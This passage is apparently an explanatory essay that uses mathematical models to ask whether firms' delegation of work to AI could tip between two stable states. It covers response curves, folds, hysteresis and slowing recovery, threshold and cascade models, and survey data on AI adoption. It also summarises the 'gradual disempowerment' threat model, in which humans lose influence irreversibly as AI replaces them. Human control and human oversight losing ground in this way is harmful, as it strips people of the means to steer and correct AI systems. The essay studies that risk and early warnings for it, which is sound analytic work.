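# Do increasing returns and threshold adoption give delegation to AI two stable states?

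## What it would take for delegation to AI to have two stable states

A stable state here is a condition to which a system returns after a small disturbance. As the system nears the point where that state disappears, it tends to recover more and more slowly, which is called critical slowing down. Ecologists and climate scientists watch for this because it can appear before a sudden change. When researchers altered the food web of a whole lake, slow recovery and growing fluctuations appeared more than a year before the lake completed its shift (Krueger, Halder and colleagues, 2026, *From Critical Transitions to Sustainability Transformations*). According to *From trends to optimized forecasts* (2026), such indicators are the most common approach to forecasting these shifts, but no such warning system will ever be perfect.

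Two papers on AI propose similar early warnings. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, model how people lose skills as they hand work to AI. In their simulations, skill collapses once AI reaches roughly 85 per cent of human expert performance, and they propose monitoring skill measurements for critical slowing down before that happens. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) suggests, less specifically, that methods akin to time-series forecasting might detect a gradual loss of human control before its worst effects arrive.

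Both hopes depend on which stable states the process has. Recovery can slow only if there is a state to recover to, and slower recovery is a sign of a coming switch that is hard to undo only if another stable state exists under the same conditions. Park and colleagues concede that current evidence supports the rates of skill loss in their model but not yet the two stable states or the threshold.

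### The argument that human influence could erode step by step

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, gives the fullest statement of the worry behind these proposals. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well because people steer them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and because these systems cannot run without people. A government funded by taxes on its citizens' work has a motive to keep them productive, and soldiers can refuse an order. AI that does the same work better and more cheaply removes the need for people, and with it much of the influence they have without noticing.

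Competition drives the change. Firms that keep strict human oversight lose ground to firms that cede control to AI, and states face the same pressure from rival states. The loss of human influence in the economy also spreads to politics, since companies that profit from replacing people can spend the money on lobbying and on shaping public opinion. This can happen without any AI system seeking power and without a single leap in capability. The end point is an "effectively irreversible" loss of human influence. Kulveit and colleagues ask for early-warning indicators of the feedback loops involved, and they list the location of any "key thresholds or tipping points" as an open research question.

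Their argument contains two pressures that a model has to separate. As AI improves, a firm may want to delegate more whatever its rivals do. A firm may also want to delegate more because its rivals do, even if AI has not improved. Improvement alone produces a steady rise in delegation, which could continue until a society delegates fully without crossing any threshold. Two stable states require the pressure from other people's delegation, or some other loop in which delegation leads to more delegation. Kulveit and colleagues describe one such loop in the labour market, where firms and workers who expect automation stop investing in human skills, and the resulting lack of skills makes automation more likely.

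Other work tends to assert the threshold without explaining it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) says that the erosion of human abilities becomes self-reinforcing "once critical thresholds are crossed". *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of the gradual scenarios, cites a 2025 paper by Krook that expects a slow decline of human autonomy to reach a tipping point. Such a threshold needs a mechanism, which has a mathematical form that one can examine.

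### Using AI and delegating to it

Delegating to AI differs from using it in who does the work and whether anyone could still take the work back. A lawyer who asks a chatbot to summarise a contract and then reads the contract herself is using AI. An insurer that lets software settle claims, and no longer employs anyone who could settle them instead, has delegated. Both may use the same product, so a survey that counts firms with an AI subscription is a poor measure of delegation.

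Researchers have proposed better signs. *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (2026) suggests measuring, in software operations, what fraction of deployments and repairs AI tools initiate and how often people override them. It also suggests looking for approval chains in which people merely sign off on what a machine proposes. Kulveit and colleagues would track the fraction of major corporate decisions made primarily by AI systems.

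The mathematics uses a similar fraction, the delegation share x. This is the fraction of organisations in a population, or of decisions in one function, in which AI does what people used to do.

### The response curve and the diagonal

Let G(x, c) be the share of organisations that would choose to delegate when a share x already does. This is the response curve. The letter c stands for the control parameter, an outside condition such as the quality or the price of AI, which changes slowly and shifts the whole curve. Suppose that organisations reconsider at random moments, on average once per unit of time. A share x goes into the review delegating and a share G comes out of it delegating, so

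dx/dt = G(x, c) − x.

Delegation rises where G exceeds x, falls where G is below x, and stays constant where the two are equal. On a graph of G against x, it stays constant where the response curve meets the 45-degree line. Weisbuch, Buskens and Vuong (2007), in *Heterogeneity and Increasing Returns May Drive Socio-Economic Transitions*, apply a discrete-time version of the same law to a car market, where a fixed proportion of buyers chooses again in each period.

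An invented population of firms makes this concrete. A share c of them would delegate whatever the others did, because AI already pays for them. Another 80 per cent look to the others: none of these would delegate if nobody did, half would if half did, and all would if everybody did. The remaining firms never delegate. A smooth S-shaped curve with these properties is

G(x, c) = c + 0.8(3x² − 2x³),

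with c somewhere between 0 and 0.2. Better or cheaper AI raises c.

Take c = 0.10. If 10 per cent of firms delegate, the formula gives G = 12.2 per cent, so delegation rises. At 30 per cent it gives 27.3, and delegation falls back. At 60 per cent it gives 61.8, and delegation rises again; at 95 per cent it gives 89.4, and delegation falls. The curve therefore crosses the diagonal three times, at 14.6, 50 and 85.4 per cent, and the movement between the crossings looks like this:

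0% → → **14.6%** ← ← 50% → → **85.4%** ← ← 100%

The two outer crossings are stable states, because if a few firms start or stop delegating, the population drifts back. The crossing at 50 per cent is unstable, because any deviation from it grows. Having two stable states under the same outside conditions is called bistability. The unstable point separates the basins of attraction of the two stable states, which are the sets of starting points that lead to each one. With the same AI at the same price, a population that starts at 45 per cent falls to about 15 per cent, and one that starts at 55 per cent rises to about 85 per cent.

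A state is stable where the response curve crosses the diagonal from above and unstable where it crosses from below. Economists read the diagram the same way in quite different markets. In *Coordination Failures and Stackelberg Leadership in Housing Development with Network Effects* (2026), for example, the middle crossing separates a low supply of housing from a high one.

### Why the slope has to exceed 1

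To cross from below the diagonal, which has a slope of 1, to above it, the response curve must have a slope greater than 1 somewhere between the two stable states. There, when delegation among other firms rises by one percentage point, the share of firms that want to delegate must rise by more than one percentage point.

This condition is stronger than strategic complementarity, which is economists' term for one actor's gain from an action rising as others take it. Any complementarity makes the response curve slope upwards, but a slope of 0.5 still leaves a single stable state. Each firm that delegates for its own reasons draws in others, which amplifies the effect of better AI, but each further round of adoption is smaller than the last, so delegation settles at one level.

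A steep stretch is not sufficient either. In the example, the slope reaches 1.2 at the midpoint for every value of c. But at c = 0.05 the steep stretch lies entirely below the diagonal, and the curve crosses the diagonal only once, at 5.8 per cent.

Differences between the actors make two stable states less likely because they flatten the response curve. In a model by Weisbuch and colleagues, the price of a product falls by k as its market share rises from zero to one, while the amount buyers are willing to pay varies over a range of width w. If buyers are spread evenly over that range, the curve's steepest slope is k/w, and two stable market shares become possible only when k is at least as large as w. *Monopoly Market with Externality*, an analysis of buyers who influence one another, similarly has only one fixed point at every price when preferences vary widely. For AI, the corresponding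 comparison would be between how much other firms' delegation changes a firm's gain from delegating and how much that gain differs across firms to begin with.

### How recovery slows

Suppose that delegation sits at a stable state x* and a small shock moves it away by an amount ε. Near x* the response curve is almost a straight line with slope G′(x*), so

dε/dt ≈ G′(x*)ε − ε = −[1 − G′(x*)]ε.

The deviation shrinks exponentially at a recovery rate of 1 − G′(x*). Without feedback, G′(x*) is zero, so the recovery rate is 1 regardless of the quality of AI. With feedback, each firm that deviates temporarily causes others to deviate too, so the return takes longer.

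The table follows the example as AI improves. Its last column assumes that firms reconsider once a year on average.

| c (firms that delegate regardless) | Low stable state | Unstable state | High stable state | Recovery rate at the low state | Years for a small deviation to halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.8% | none | none | 0.74 | 0.9 |
| 10% | 14.6% | 50.0% | 85.4% | 0.40 | 1.7 |
| 12% | 21.5% | 38.9% | 89.6% | 0.19 | 3.7 |
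| 12.5% | 25.0% | 34.5% | 90.5% | 0.10 | 6.9 |
| 12.7% | 28.1% | 31.1% | 90.8% | 0.03 | 23 |
| 13% | none | none | 91.3% | – | – |

As c rises, the low stable state and the unstable state approach each other. They meet at x ≈ 29.6 per cent when c ≈ 12.72 per cent, and both vanish. This value of the control parameter is a fold. The response curve touches the diagonal there without crossing it, so its slope equals 1 and the recovery rate is zero. Close to the fold, the recovery rate falls with the square root of the remaining distance in c, so it drops most steeply just before the fold. Past the fold, there is no stable state near 30 per cent, and delegation climbs to about 91 per cent.

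*Early warning signals* (2013), by Boettiger, Ross and Hastings, gives a general definition of critical slowing down that covers systems with many variables. It means that the dominant eigenvalue, which sets the slowest rate of return to equilibrium, approaches zero. With the single variable x, that eigenvalue is the recovery rate with a minus sign. An observer can see this change without waiting for a large shock, because when deviations last longer, the effects of successive small shocks accumulate. The variance of x then grows, and each measurement resembles the previous one more closely.

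All this assumes that c changes slowly compared with the recovery of x. The last column of the table shows how demanding that assumption is. When a deviation takes seven years to halve, AI would have to stay nearly unchanged for a decade or more before anyone could observe the whole recovery.

### Hysteresis

Suppose c has passed the fold and delegation has jumped to 91 per cent. Regulators, or a rise in the price of AI, then bring c back to 12 per cent, where only about a fifth of firms delegated before the jump. Delegation slips to 89.6 per cent and stays there, because the high stable state still exists. That state disappears only when c drops below 7.3 per cent, at a second fold, and delegation then collapses to about 9 per cent. This is called hysteresis, and it means that reversing the switch takes a larger change in c than the one that caused it.

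Weisbuch and colleagues obtain such a loop for an environmentally friendly car. With strong increasing returns, the car's list price at zero market share has to fall almost to 0.7, in the model's units, before it can take over the market, and has to rise almost to 1.3 before it loses the market again. The model of AI adoption in *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues, 2026) has a wider gap between its two thresholds. On a scale where unaided work at full skill has a payoff of 1, the population jumps to high adoption when the basic benefit of AI rises to about 0.925, and jumps back when it falls to about 0.325. The loop disappears if AI-assisted work loses enough of its value as more people produce it, because the model then has a single equilibrium at every level of benefit.

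Hysteresis makes reversal difficult but not impossible. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) reserves the term permanent disempowerment for cases in which people have lost their influence and will never again have realistic means to restore it; dependence or temporary delegation does not qualify. The example can meet a version of that standard if all firms, instead of 80 per cent of them, look to the others. Universal delegation then remains stable even at c = 0, when no firm would delegate on its own account. A deterioration of AI that acts through c could then no longer restore the old state. Someone would have to move more than half of the firms at once.

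Delegation can also become permanent without a second stable state. If people get rid of the records, training and staff that a function needs, they may be unable to take it back, even if delegation rose smoothly. And if AI stays better and cheaper, a single high stable state is enough to keep delegation high.

### Three things that go by the name of tipping

Researchers disagree about what a tipping point is. Krueger and colleagues report that some definitions admit gradual change, while others require feedback, a threshold and persistence. In their view, "Abruptness alone is neither necessary nor sufficient" for a tipping point. In discussions of AI, the term is used for fast growth, cascades and the loss of a stable state, but the theory of slowing recovery applies only to the loss of a stable state.

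Delegation can grow fast simply because c grows fast. If a good product halves in price within a year, many firms may delegate that year without influencing one another, and they would stop delegating if the price went back up. Imitation can produce logistic growth, an S-shaped rise over time, even when there is only one stable state.

A cascade is a chain of adoptions in which each one triggers the next. It depends on firms' adoption thresholds, which differ. One firm may delegate once 10 per cent of the others have, while another waits until 40 per cent have. The spread of thresholds determines whether the chain runs through the whole population or stops after a few firms. A cascade may also start while the old state is still stable. At c = 12 per cent in the example, a government mandate that raised delegation from 21.5 to 40 per cent would push it past the unstable point, and more firms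 would then follow until delegation reached about 90 per cent. The recovery rate before the mandate would have been 0.19, with no fall towards zero.

The warning was designed for the loss of a stable state at a fold. In *Tipping points in complex ecological systems*, Hastings, Petrovskii and colleagues (2026) treat this as the baseline case and also describe switches caused by a single large shock, by random fluctuations, or by conditions that change too fast for the system to follow. Conversely, Boettiger and colleagues caution that some systems slow down with no abrupt shift ahead of them.

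### Four questions for any proposed mechanism

Anyone who proposes that increasing returns, social pressure or lost skill gives delegation two stable states has to answer four questions, and answering one does not settle the next.

1. Is there feedback? With the quality and price of AI held fixed, an organisation's gain from delegating must depend on how much others delegate, or on how much it has delegated itself. Firms that all adopt in the same year do not show this, since they all face the same new products.

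2. Is the slope above 1, and in the right place? A rise of ten points in delegation by others has to make more than ten points' worth of firms want to delegate, and the steep stretch has to lie where the response curve crosses the diagonal. Evidence that firms imitate each other somewhat leaves this open.

3. Can the change be reversed, and how far would conditions have to go back? A return along the same path points to a single stable state. A return that begins only at a much worse quality or higher price of AI points to hysteresis, unless slow habits or long contracts explain the delay.

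4. Does recovery slow before the switch? The observer needs frequent measurements of delegation itself, small shocks that leave it within its basin, and outside conditions that change slowly in comparison with the recovery. A fold can be real and still give no usable warning if AI improves faster than organisations reconsider.

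## Why a steep adoption curve does not show a tipping point

Adoption of a new technology usually starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off, so the share of adopters plotted against time forms an S. A system can produce this curve when it passes through a fold and moves from one stable state to another. But much the same curve appears when firms copy one another with only one stable state to reach, or when they ignore one another and respond to a falling price. The steep middle of the S is therefore not enough to show that a system left one stable state for another.

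### Logistic growth

The simplest equation that produces an S is logistic growth,

dx/dt = rx(1 − x).

Firms that delegate (x) meet firms that do not (1 − x) and convert some of them at a rate r, and no firm goes back. Adoption therefore grows at dx/dt = rx(1 − x), which is zero at x = 0 and at x = 1. Near zero, dx/dt ≈ rx, so a few adopters multiply exponentially and zero is unstable. Near full adoption, the share of holdouts y = 1 − x obeys dy/dt ≈ −ry and shrinks to zero, so full adoption is stable, with a recovery rate of r. The corresponding response curve, G(x) = x + rx(1 − x), starts with a slope above 1 but stays above the diagonal until full adoption, so there is no second basin.

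Under this equation the odds of adoption, x/(1 − x), grow by a factor of e^r in each unit of time. When adoption rises from 10 to 90 per cent, the odds rise from 1/9 to 9, an 81-fold increase that takes (ln 81)/r, or about 4.4/r. That is almost nine years if r is 0.5 a year, and a little over two years if r is 2 a year. A larger r makes the curve steeper without adding a stable state.

Adoption grows fastest at the inflection point, x = 50 per cent, which people tend to mistake for a tipping point. A bifurcation is a change in the number or stability of equilibria as an outside condition varies, and neither changes at the inflection point. Growth slows afterwards only because fewer firms are left to adopt.

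Contagion does have a critical point, where the stable level of adoption reaches zero. If firms also give up delegating at a rate m, then dx/dt = rx(1 − x) − mx, which has the same form as the simplest model of an infection that leaves no immunity. As Krueger and colleagues explain, such an infection persists only if each case causes more than one other, which here means r > m. Adoption then settles at 1 − m/r and returns to that level after a small disturbance at a rate of r − m. This recovery slows as r falls towards m, but the stable level falls smoothly to zero, with no jump and no hysteresis.

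Frank Bass's 1969 model of first purchases of consumer goods adds people who adopt without imitating others: dx/dt = (p + qx)(1 − x), where x is the share who have adopted, p represents independent adoption and q represents imitation. For any positive p, full adoption is the only equilibrium, yet the curve is still an S whenever q exceeds p. When the model is fitted to sales data, the estimate of q also includes the effects of anything else that made adoption accelerate, so a large q does not necessarily show strong imitation, though analysts often read it that way.

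### Independent firms and a falling price

A falling price can produce a steep adoption curve without a tipping point. Suppose that firms value delegation differently, and that each delegates once the price drops below its own valuation, regardless of what other firms do. Suppose also that the firm at the 90th percentile values delegation 16 times as highly as the firm at the 10th. If the price halves every year, adoption climbs from 10 to 90 per cent in four years. If the logarithms of the valuations follow a bell-shaped logistic distribution, adoption follows a logistic curve exactly, with a growth rate of r ≈ 1.1 per year.

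When firms decide independently, there is no feedback, so at each price the response curve is a horizontal line and crosses the diagonal once. With a suitable price path, such firms can produce any rising adoption curve, so an adoption curve alone cannot rule out that firms decided independently.

Growing confidence can have a similar effect. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) summarises a model by Acemoglu and Lensman in which a new technology might cause a disaster. Each year without a disaster makes people more optimistic, so adoption starts slowly and accelerates.

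### A passage through a fold

Adoption in the previous section's invented population, which has its fold at c ≈ 12.7 per cent, can also follow an S-curve. Suppose the population starts at its low stable state with c = 5 per cent, c rises by two percentage points a year until it reaches 20 per cent, and firms reconsider once a year on average. Delegation then passes 10 per cent in the third year, 50 per cent just before the tenth and 90 per cent in the fourteenth.

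The population crosses the fold in the fourth year, when only 13 or 14 per cent of firms delegate and the share is growing by about three percentage points a year. The crossing is not visible in the adoption curve. Growth peaks more than seven years later, at almost 13 points a year, so anyone who took the steepest part of the curve for the tipping point would date it too late, even though this population does tip.

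### What tells the processes apart

The differences lie in what would happen under other conditions.

| Process | A higher starting share at a fixed price | The price returns to its old level |
|---|---|---|
| Contagion with some abandonment | Same final share, reached sooner | Adoption returns to its old stable state |
| Independent firms, falling price | Same final share | Adoption returns to its old share |
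| Passage through a fold | Possibly a different final share | Adoption stays high unless the price rises well beyond its old level |

The shape of the curve does give some information about the mechanism. H. Peyton Young's *Innovation Diffusion in Heterogeneous Populations* (2009) shows how adoption accelerates under different mechanisms. If each firm has its own constant chance of adopting at any time, growth slows from the first day, so an S-shaped curve rules this mechanism out. Under contagion, the rate at which the remaining firms adopt, divided by the share that has already adopted, cannot rise over time, because the most receptive firms adopt first. In the logistic equation this ratio is constant and equal to r. If firms instead wait until enough others have adopted, the ratio can rise for a while, as one group's adoption meets the next group's threshold.

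These tests assume that outside conditions stay constant. A falling price can make the ratio rise without any influence between firms.

### The doctors who seemed to copy each other

Even detailed data on who knows whom can mislead if they omit a common cause. In the 1950s Coleman, Katz and Menzel studied how doctors in four Illinois cities began to prescribe tetracycline, then a new antibiotic. They used pharmacies' prescription records and asked the doctors whom they turned to for advice and company. The study, published as *Medical Innovation* (1966), became a standard example of a practice spreading from colleague to colleague.

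In *Medical Innovation Revisited* (2001), Van den Bulte and Lilien reanalyzed the data and added a record of how heavily drug companies had advertised, which earlier analyses had lacked. Once they controlled for marketing, the contagion effects disappeared. Doctors who knew each other had been facing the same sales campaign at the same time. The finding concerns a single drug and does not show that professionals never imitate one another. But firms choosing AI products are in a similar position, since they hear from the same vendors.

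### The US Census series

The most frequent data on AI use by firms come from the US Census Bureau's biweekly Business Trends and Outlook Survey. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) documents two changes to the survey's question. The Bureau first asked whether a business had used AI in producing goods or services during the last two weeks. In November 2025 it widened this to any business function, and in October 2026, after an executive order, it replaced "AI" with "Super Intelligence or SI". In the table below, the figures for the original question come from Yu and colleagues, and the later ones come from *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a compilation by the consultancy Kent Applied. The last column gives the r that a logistic curve would need to connect the two figures.

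| Census question | Period | First figure | Last figure | r per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI in producing goods or services | October 2023 to October 2025 | 3.7% | 10% | 0.53 |
| AI in any business function | November 2025 to early October 2026 | 17.3% | 24.6% | 0.50 |
| "Super Intelligence or SI" in any business function | October to 1 November 2026 | 24.2% | 25.0% | too short to tell |

A graph that joined the first two series would show use rising from 10 to 17 per cent within weeks, purely because the question's wording changed. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, finds that the new question raised reported use by 47 per cent in professional services but by 159 per cent in manufacturing, so no single correction factor can join the series.

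Adoption sped up within the old series. In *Business AI adoption accelerated before the survey changed*, Poleg fits two straight lines and finds that the trend steepened from 1.2 to 4.4 percentage points a year around August 2024, though he calls the breakpoint exploratory. Yu and colleagues report a gain of 2.3 points in the year to October 2024 and 4.0 points in the next. The corresponding values of the logistic growth rate r are 0.51 and 0.55, so logistic growth at a nearly constant rate would have produced almost all of this acceleration without a change of regime.

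In the second series, however, r rose from about 0.4 before April 2026 to about 0.6 between then and early October. By Young's test, this rise would count against simple contagion if conditions had been constant, but AI products kept improving, and the biweekly figures sometimes move by more than a point for no apparent reason. Firms' forecasts are just as ambiguous. In late April 2026, according to Yu and colleagues, 23.0 per cent of firms expected to be using AI within six months, but 24.6 per cent were using it by early October. Firms may have underestimated how much others would influence them, or AI may have improved more than they expected.

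People have also misread short stretches of data as a decline. In September 2025 a chart by Apollo Global Management, an investment firm, appeared to show large companies retreating from AI. Use among firms with 250 or more employees had fallen from about 14 to 12 per cent. Under the wider question, Willison's averages for firms of the same size rise from about 30 per cent in February 2026 to 40.7 per cent in October.

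### Where on the curve are firms now?

Estimates of AI adoption depend on what is counted. Allen compares three surveys for late 2025: 18 per cent of US firms used AI, 41 per cent of workers used generative AI at work, and 78 per cent of the workforce was employed at firms that had adopted AI. These figures are compatible because large firms adopt AI at the highest rates and employ most people, while 57 per cent of US firms have fewer than five employees. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) counts payments instead of asking firms about use, and reports that more than half of businesses were paying for an AI product or service by September 2026.

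Whether growth appears to be speeding up or slowing down also depends on the survey. AI use among German firms with at least ten employees rose from 26 to 37 per cent in a single year, according to *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), a release by Destatis, the national statistical office. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that use among graduates of a Goldman Sachs programme for small US businesses rose from 56 per cent in 2024 to 77 and then 86 per cent. Growth in this group, which does not represent small businesses in general, is already slowing. An inflection point whose date changes with the survey is unlikely to be a property of the economy.

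### Use is wide and shallow

None of these figures measures the delegation share x, and the gap between use and delegation is large. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026 for *Firm Data on AI*. They found that 69 per cent of firms used AI and that 75 per cent expected to within three years, so by this measure adoption is already close to the level firms expect. But the executives used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, and about nine in ten saw no effect on employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. They expected effects over the next three, including an average fall in employment of 0.7 per cent.

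The Census Bureau also asked how extensively firms used AI, in a supplementary survey from November 2025 to February 2026. About 117,000 businesses answered, roughly a tenth of those it approached. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) report that 57 per cent of the firms using AI used it in three or fewer business functions, and that 66 per cent used it solely to help people with their tasks. Of the firms that had replaced tasks with AI, 71 per cent had done so for only a small number. Since about 18 per cent of firms used AI at all, these proportions imply that at most 6 per cent of US firms had handed any task over to it, and that fewer than 2 per cent had handed over more than a few. This is the closest thing to a national estimate of delegation, but it covers only one period, so it can't show how delegation has changed over time.

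The figures are higher among the largest companies. Yu and colleagues had a language model grade the annual reports of S&P 500 firms and judged that 11 per cent had built AI deeply into their business processes in 2025, while another 10 per cent used it in production. The two groups made up 5 per cent in 2022, and two-thirds of them were technology firms. The grades depend on what companies choose to tell investors.

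Use can also deepen without any new adopters. Using OpenAI's internal data, Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026) find in *How Organizations Use AI* that the amount of text ChatGPT Enterprise produced for its customers grew sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. About half of that growth came from firms that had already adopted it, so a yes-or-no survey of adoption would have missed it. But more text does not necessarily mean more delegation, because a person may still check and decide everything.

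A smooth national curve is not evidence against tipping either. Castellacci (2026), in *From the firm- to the application-level*, points out that one firm may run many AI applications at once, so any figure for the whole firm averages over very different applications. Suppose every US insurer raised the share of claims decisions it delegates to AI from 15 to 85 per cent within a year. If those insurers already used AI for marketing, the Census figure would not change.

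## Adoption thresholds and cascades among firms

Threshold models describe how one firm's decision to delegate to AI affects the next, which a national adoption curve does not show. Each firm has an adoption threshold, the share of other firms that must delegate before it does. Given these thresholds, one can calculate how far delegation will spread.

The idea of an adoption threshold comes from sociology. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, used riots as his main example, but he meant the model for any yes-or-no decision whose costs and benefits depend on how many others make it, including strikes, migration and the adoption of innovations. A person's threshold is the point at which the benefits of joining begin to exceed the costs, so two people can share a threshold for different reasons. One insurer might delegate claims handling to AI early because its staff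 are expensive, and another because its managers do not mind taking the blame if something no competitor has tried goes wrong.

### A crowd of 100

Granovetter imagines 100 people in a square whose thresholds for joining a riot run from 0 to 99, with one person at each number. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 sees one rioter and joins, which brings in the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

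If someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the first rioter still breaks a window, but nobody is willing to be the second, and the riot ends with one participant. The average threshold has risen only from 49.50 to 49.51. A newspaper would describe a crowd of radicals in the original case and a lone troublemaker in the new one, although 99 of the 100 people are the same. Likewise, if one industry delegates most of its claims decisions to AI and another delegates almost none, firms in the first are not necessarily keener on AI.

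Chance alone can produce such differences. Suppose thresholds in a large city are spread evenly and crowds of 100 form at random. Granovetter calculates that 37 per cent of these crowds contain nobody with a threshold of 0, so nobody starts rioting. Another 14 per cent contain one such person but nobody with a threshold of 1. About half of the crowds therefore end with at most one rioter, while others from the same city produce much larger riots. An industry of a few dozen firms is also a small sample, so chance could affect adoption there in the same way.

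### The response curve as a count of thresholds

Let F(x) be the share of the population whose threshold is x or lower. If a share r(t) has joined by round t, everyone with a threshold up to r(t) takes part in the next round, so

r(t + 1) = F[r(t)].

F is therefore the response curve G of the earlier sections, and the process stops where F meets the diagonal. In the original crowd, F stays one person above the diagonal, so the chain continues until all 100 people have joined. Changing one threshold makes the curve touch the diagonal at one rioter. That equilibrium is precarious, because if a second person joined for any reason, both people with threshold 2 would follow and the chain would restart.

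The slope of F at x is the density of thresholds there, which measures how many firms are waiting for roughly that level of adoption. Thresholds spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent have a density of 1 everywhere. Two stable states can exist only if the density exceeds 1 somewhere between them.

At a stable state x\*, the recovery rate is 1 − F′(x\*). Recovery is therefore slow when many firms have thresholds close to the present share, because a small deviation then changes many decisions. The recovery rate gives information about firms that are nearly ready to delegate, but not about firms with much higher thresholds, which determine how far a cascade would run.

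### Thresholds on a bell curve

Granovetter next gives the 100 people normally distributed thresholds with a mean of 25 and varies only the standard deviation σ. He treats thresholds below zero as zero. In percentage points,

F(x) = 100 Φ((x − 25)/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. He plots the equilibrium that a crowd reaches when it starts from nobody. It creeps up to about six people as σ grows, and then, at a σ of about 12.2, it leaps to nearly 100.

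The table also gives the unstable state and the recovery rate, which follow from the same distribution. The last column again assumes that each firm reconsiders at random moments, once a year on average.

| Standard deviation σ | Low stable state | Unstable state | Recovery rate 1 − F′ | Years for a small deviation to halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.8% | 14.4% | 0.79 | 0.9 |
| 11 | 1.7% | 12.2% | 0.61 | 1.1 |
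| 12 | 4.0% | 8.6% | 0.28 | 2.5 |
| 12.2 | 5.5% | 6.9% | 0.09 | 7.6 |
| 12.3 | none | none | – | – |

The low stable state and the unstable state meet at a share of about 6.2 per cent when σ is about 12.22. This is a fold, and recovery does slow before it. As recovery slows, the disturbance needed to tip the population shrinks from more than 13 percentage points to less than 1.5. A stable state near 100 per cent exists in every row, so making the firms more alike again would not bring delegation back down.

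The average threshold stays the same in this example, but a wider spread puts more firms at both extremes, and those at the lower end start the chain. Granovetter saw no obvious sociological reason why such a slight widening should have so large an effect. With AI, a more natural change is for every firm's threshold to fall as the products improve. If σ stays at 10 and the mean falls from 25, the recovery rate reaches 0.5 when the mean is 22.5 and zero when it is 21.4. Most of the slowing happens over the last few points of that fall.

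### Firms with identical thresholds

If every firm instead has the same threshold θ, F is zero below θ and one above it. No delegation and full delegation are then both stable, and the curve is flat at each, so the recovery rate is 1.

As AI improves, the threshold θ might fall from 25 per cent to 10 and then to 1. The recovery rate at the low state stays at 1 throughout, because a disturbance smaller than θ changes nobody's decision. Only the largest disturbance the population can absorb shrinks. When θ reaches zero, or when a shock exceeds it, every firm wants to delegate at once. The population has two stable states and can switch abruptly from the low one to the high one, but recovery does not slow before the switch.

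Populations with nearly identical thresholds come close to this case. With a standard deviation of 2 points, the recovery rate falls from 0.5 to zero while the mean threshold drops by only 0.15 points, from 5.76 to 5.61. With a standard deviation of 10, the mean must drop by a full point to produce the same fall. Firms that buy from the same vendors and answer to the same regulator may well have similar thresholds, which would leave an observer little time to notice the slowing. At the other extreme, with a mean of 25 and a standard deviation above 12.22, the low state no longer exists. Slowing recovery is therefore a practical warning only if thresholds differ enough to make the slowing visible but not so much that one of the two stable states disappears.

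### Firms that decide regardless of others

Wiedermann, Smith and colleagues (2020) point out in *A network-based microfoundation of Granovetter's threshold model for social tipping* that a bell curve of thresholds usually predicts that either almost nobody acts or everybody does. But real populations also contain people who will never take part, however many others do.

They therefore divide the population into people who certainly act, people who might act depending on others, and people who never act. If a is the share who certainly act and p is the share who act at least potentially, then

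r(t + 1) = a + (p − a)F[r(t)].

The invented population of firms in the first section has this form. Here a equals c, the share of firms that delegate regardless of what others do, and p − a is the 80 per cent whose choice depends on the other firms.

Wiedermann and colleagues also derive F instead of assuming it. Their simulations randomly link 100,000 people, who have ten contacts each on average. Everyone who might act joins once more than the same fraction ρ of their contacts have joined. Because people have different contacts, they join at very different levels of adoption in the whole population, which produces a smooth response curve. For example, one person may see four active contacts out of ten when a tenth of the population is active, while another may not see four until half of it is. The case without any slowing therefore requires firms that are identical and also see the same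 level of adoption.

With ρ at 40 per cent, the equation has a saddle-node bifurcation, or fold. If 67 per cent of the population might act, a slow rise in the share who certainly act leads to a jump, with hysteresis when that share falls again. If only 58 per cent might act, the same rise produces a smooth increase. The fold first appears at a cusp, where the two regimes meet.

In the invented population of firms, suppose a share C looks to the others. The steepest slope of the response curve is then 1.5C, so two stable states are possible only if C exceeds two-thirds, the value at the cusp. With C at 80 per cent there is a fold. If a quarter of those firms decided independently instead, C would be 60 per cent and delegation would rise smoothly as AI improved. The exact fraction depends on the curve, but the number of firms open to influence matters as much as how strongly each one reacts.

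Wiedermann and colleagues did not test whether early-warning indicators work in their model and leave this to future work. Some indicators require people to occasionally start or stop acting spontaneously, which the simulations do not include. Wiedermann and colleagues also assume that people respond to one another within days to months, move between the certain and undecided groups over months to years, and change their personal thresholds over years to decades. The order of these time scales might be different for delegation to AI, because products change within months while a firm may reconsider whether to delegate a function only when a contract ends.

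A reported critical mass does not by itself establish a fold of this kind. Everall, Tschofenig and colleagues (2025), in *The Pareto effect in tipping social networks*, put the average tipping point near 25 per cent of the population, but in their quantitative analysis they count a norm as tipping whenever it goes from minority to majority.

### Firms that watch only a few others

People give some members of a crowd more weight than others. Granovetter considers a man with a threshold of 50 per cent in a crowd of 100, of whom 48 are rioting. If he weighs everyone equally, he stays out. But if he knows 20 of the people there, 15 of those are rioting, and friends count double, he perceives 63 rioters out of 120, or 52.5 per cent, and joins. When Granovetter's collaborator simulated such friendships in the crowd with thresholds from 0 to 99, the equilibrium of 100 rioters was extremely fragile.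 In most versions, the most common result was a single rioter.

*A simple model of global cascades on random networks* (Watts, 2002) bases its theory on local influence. Each actor, here a firm, has k contacts and adopts once at least a fraction φ of them have. At first almost no firms have adopted, and then one does for outside reasons.

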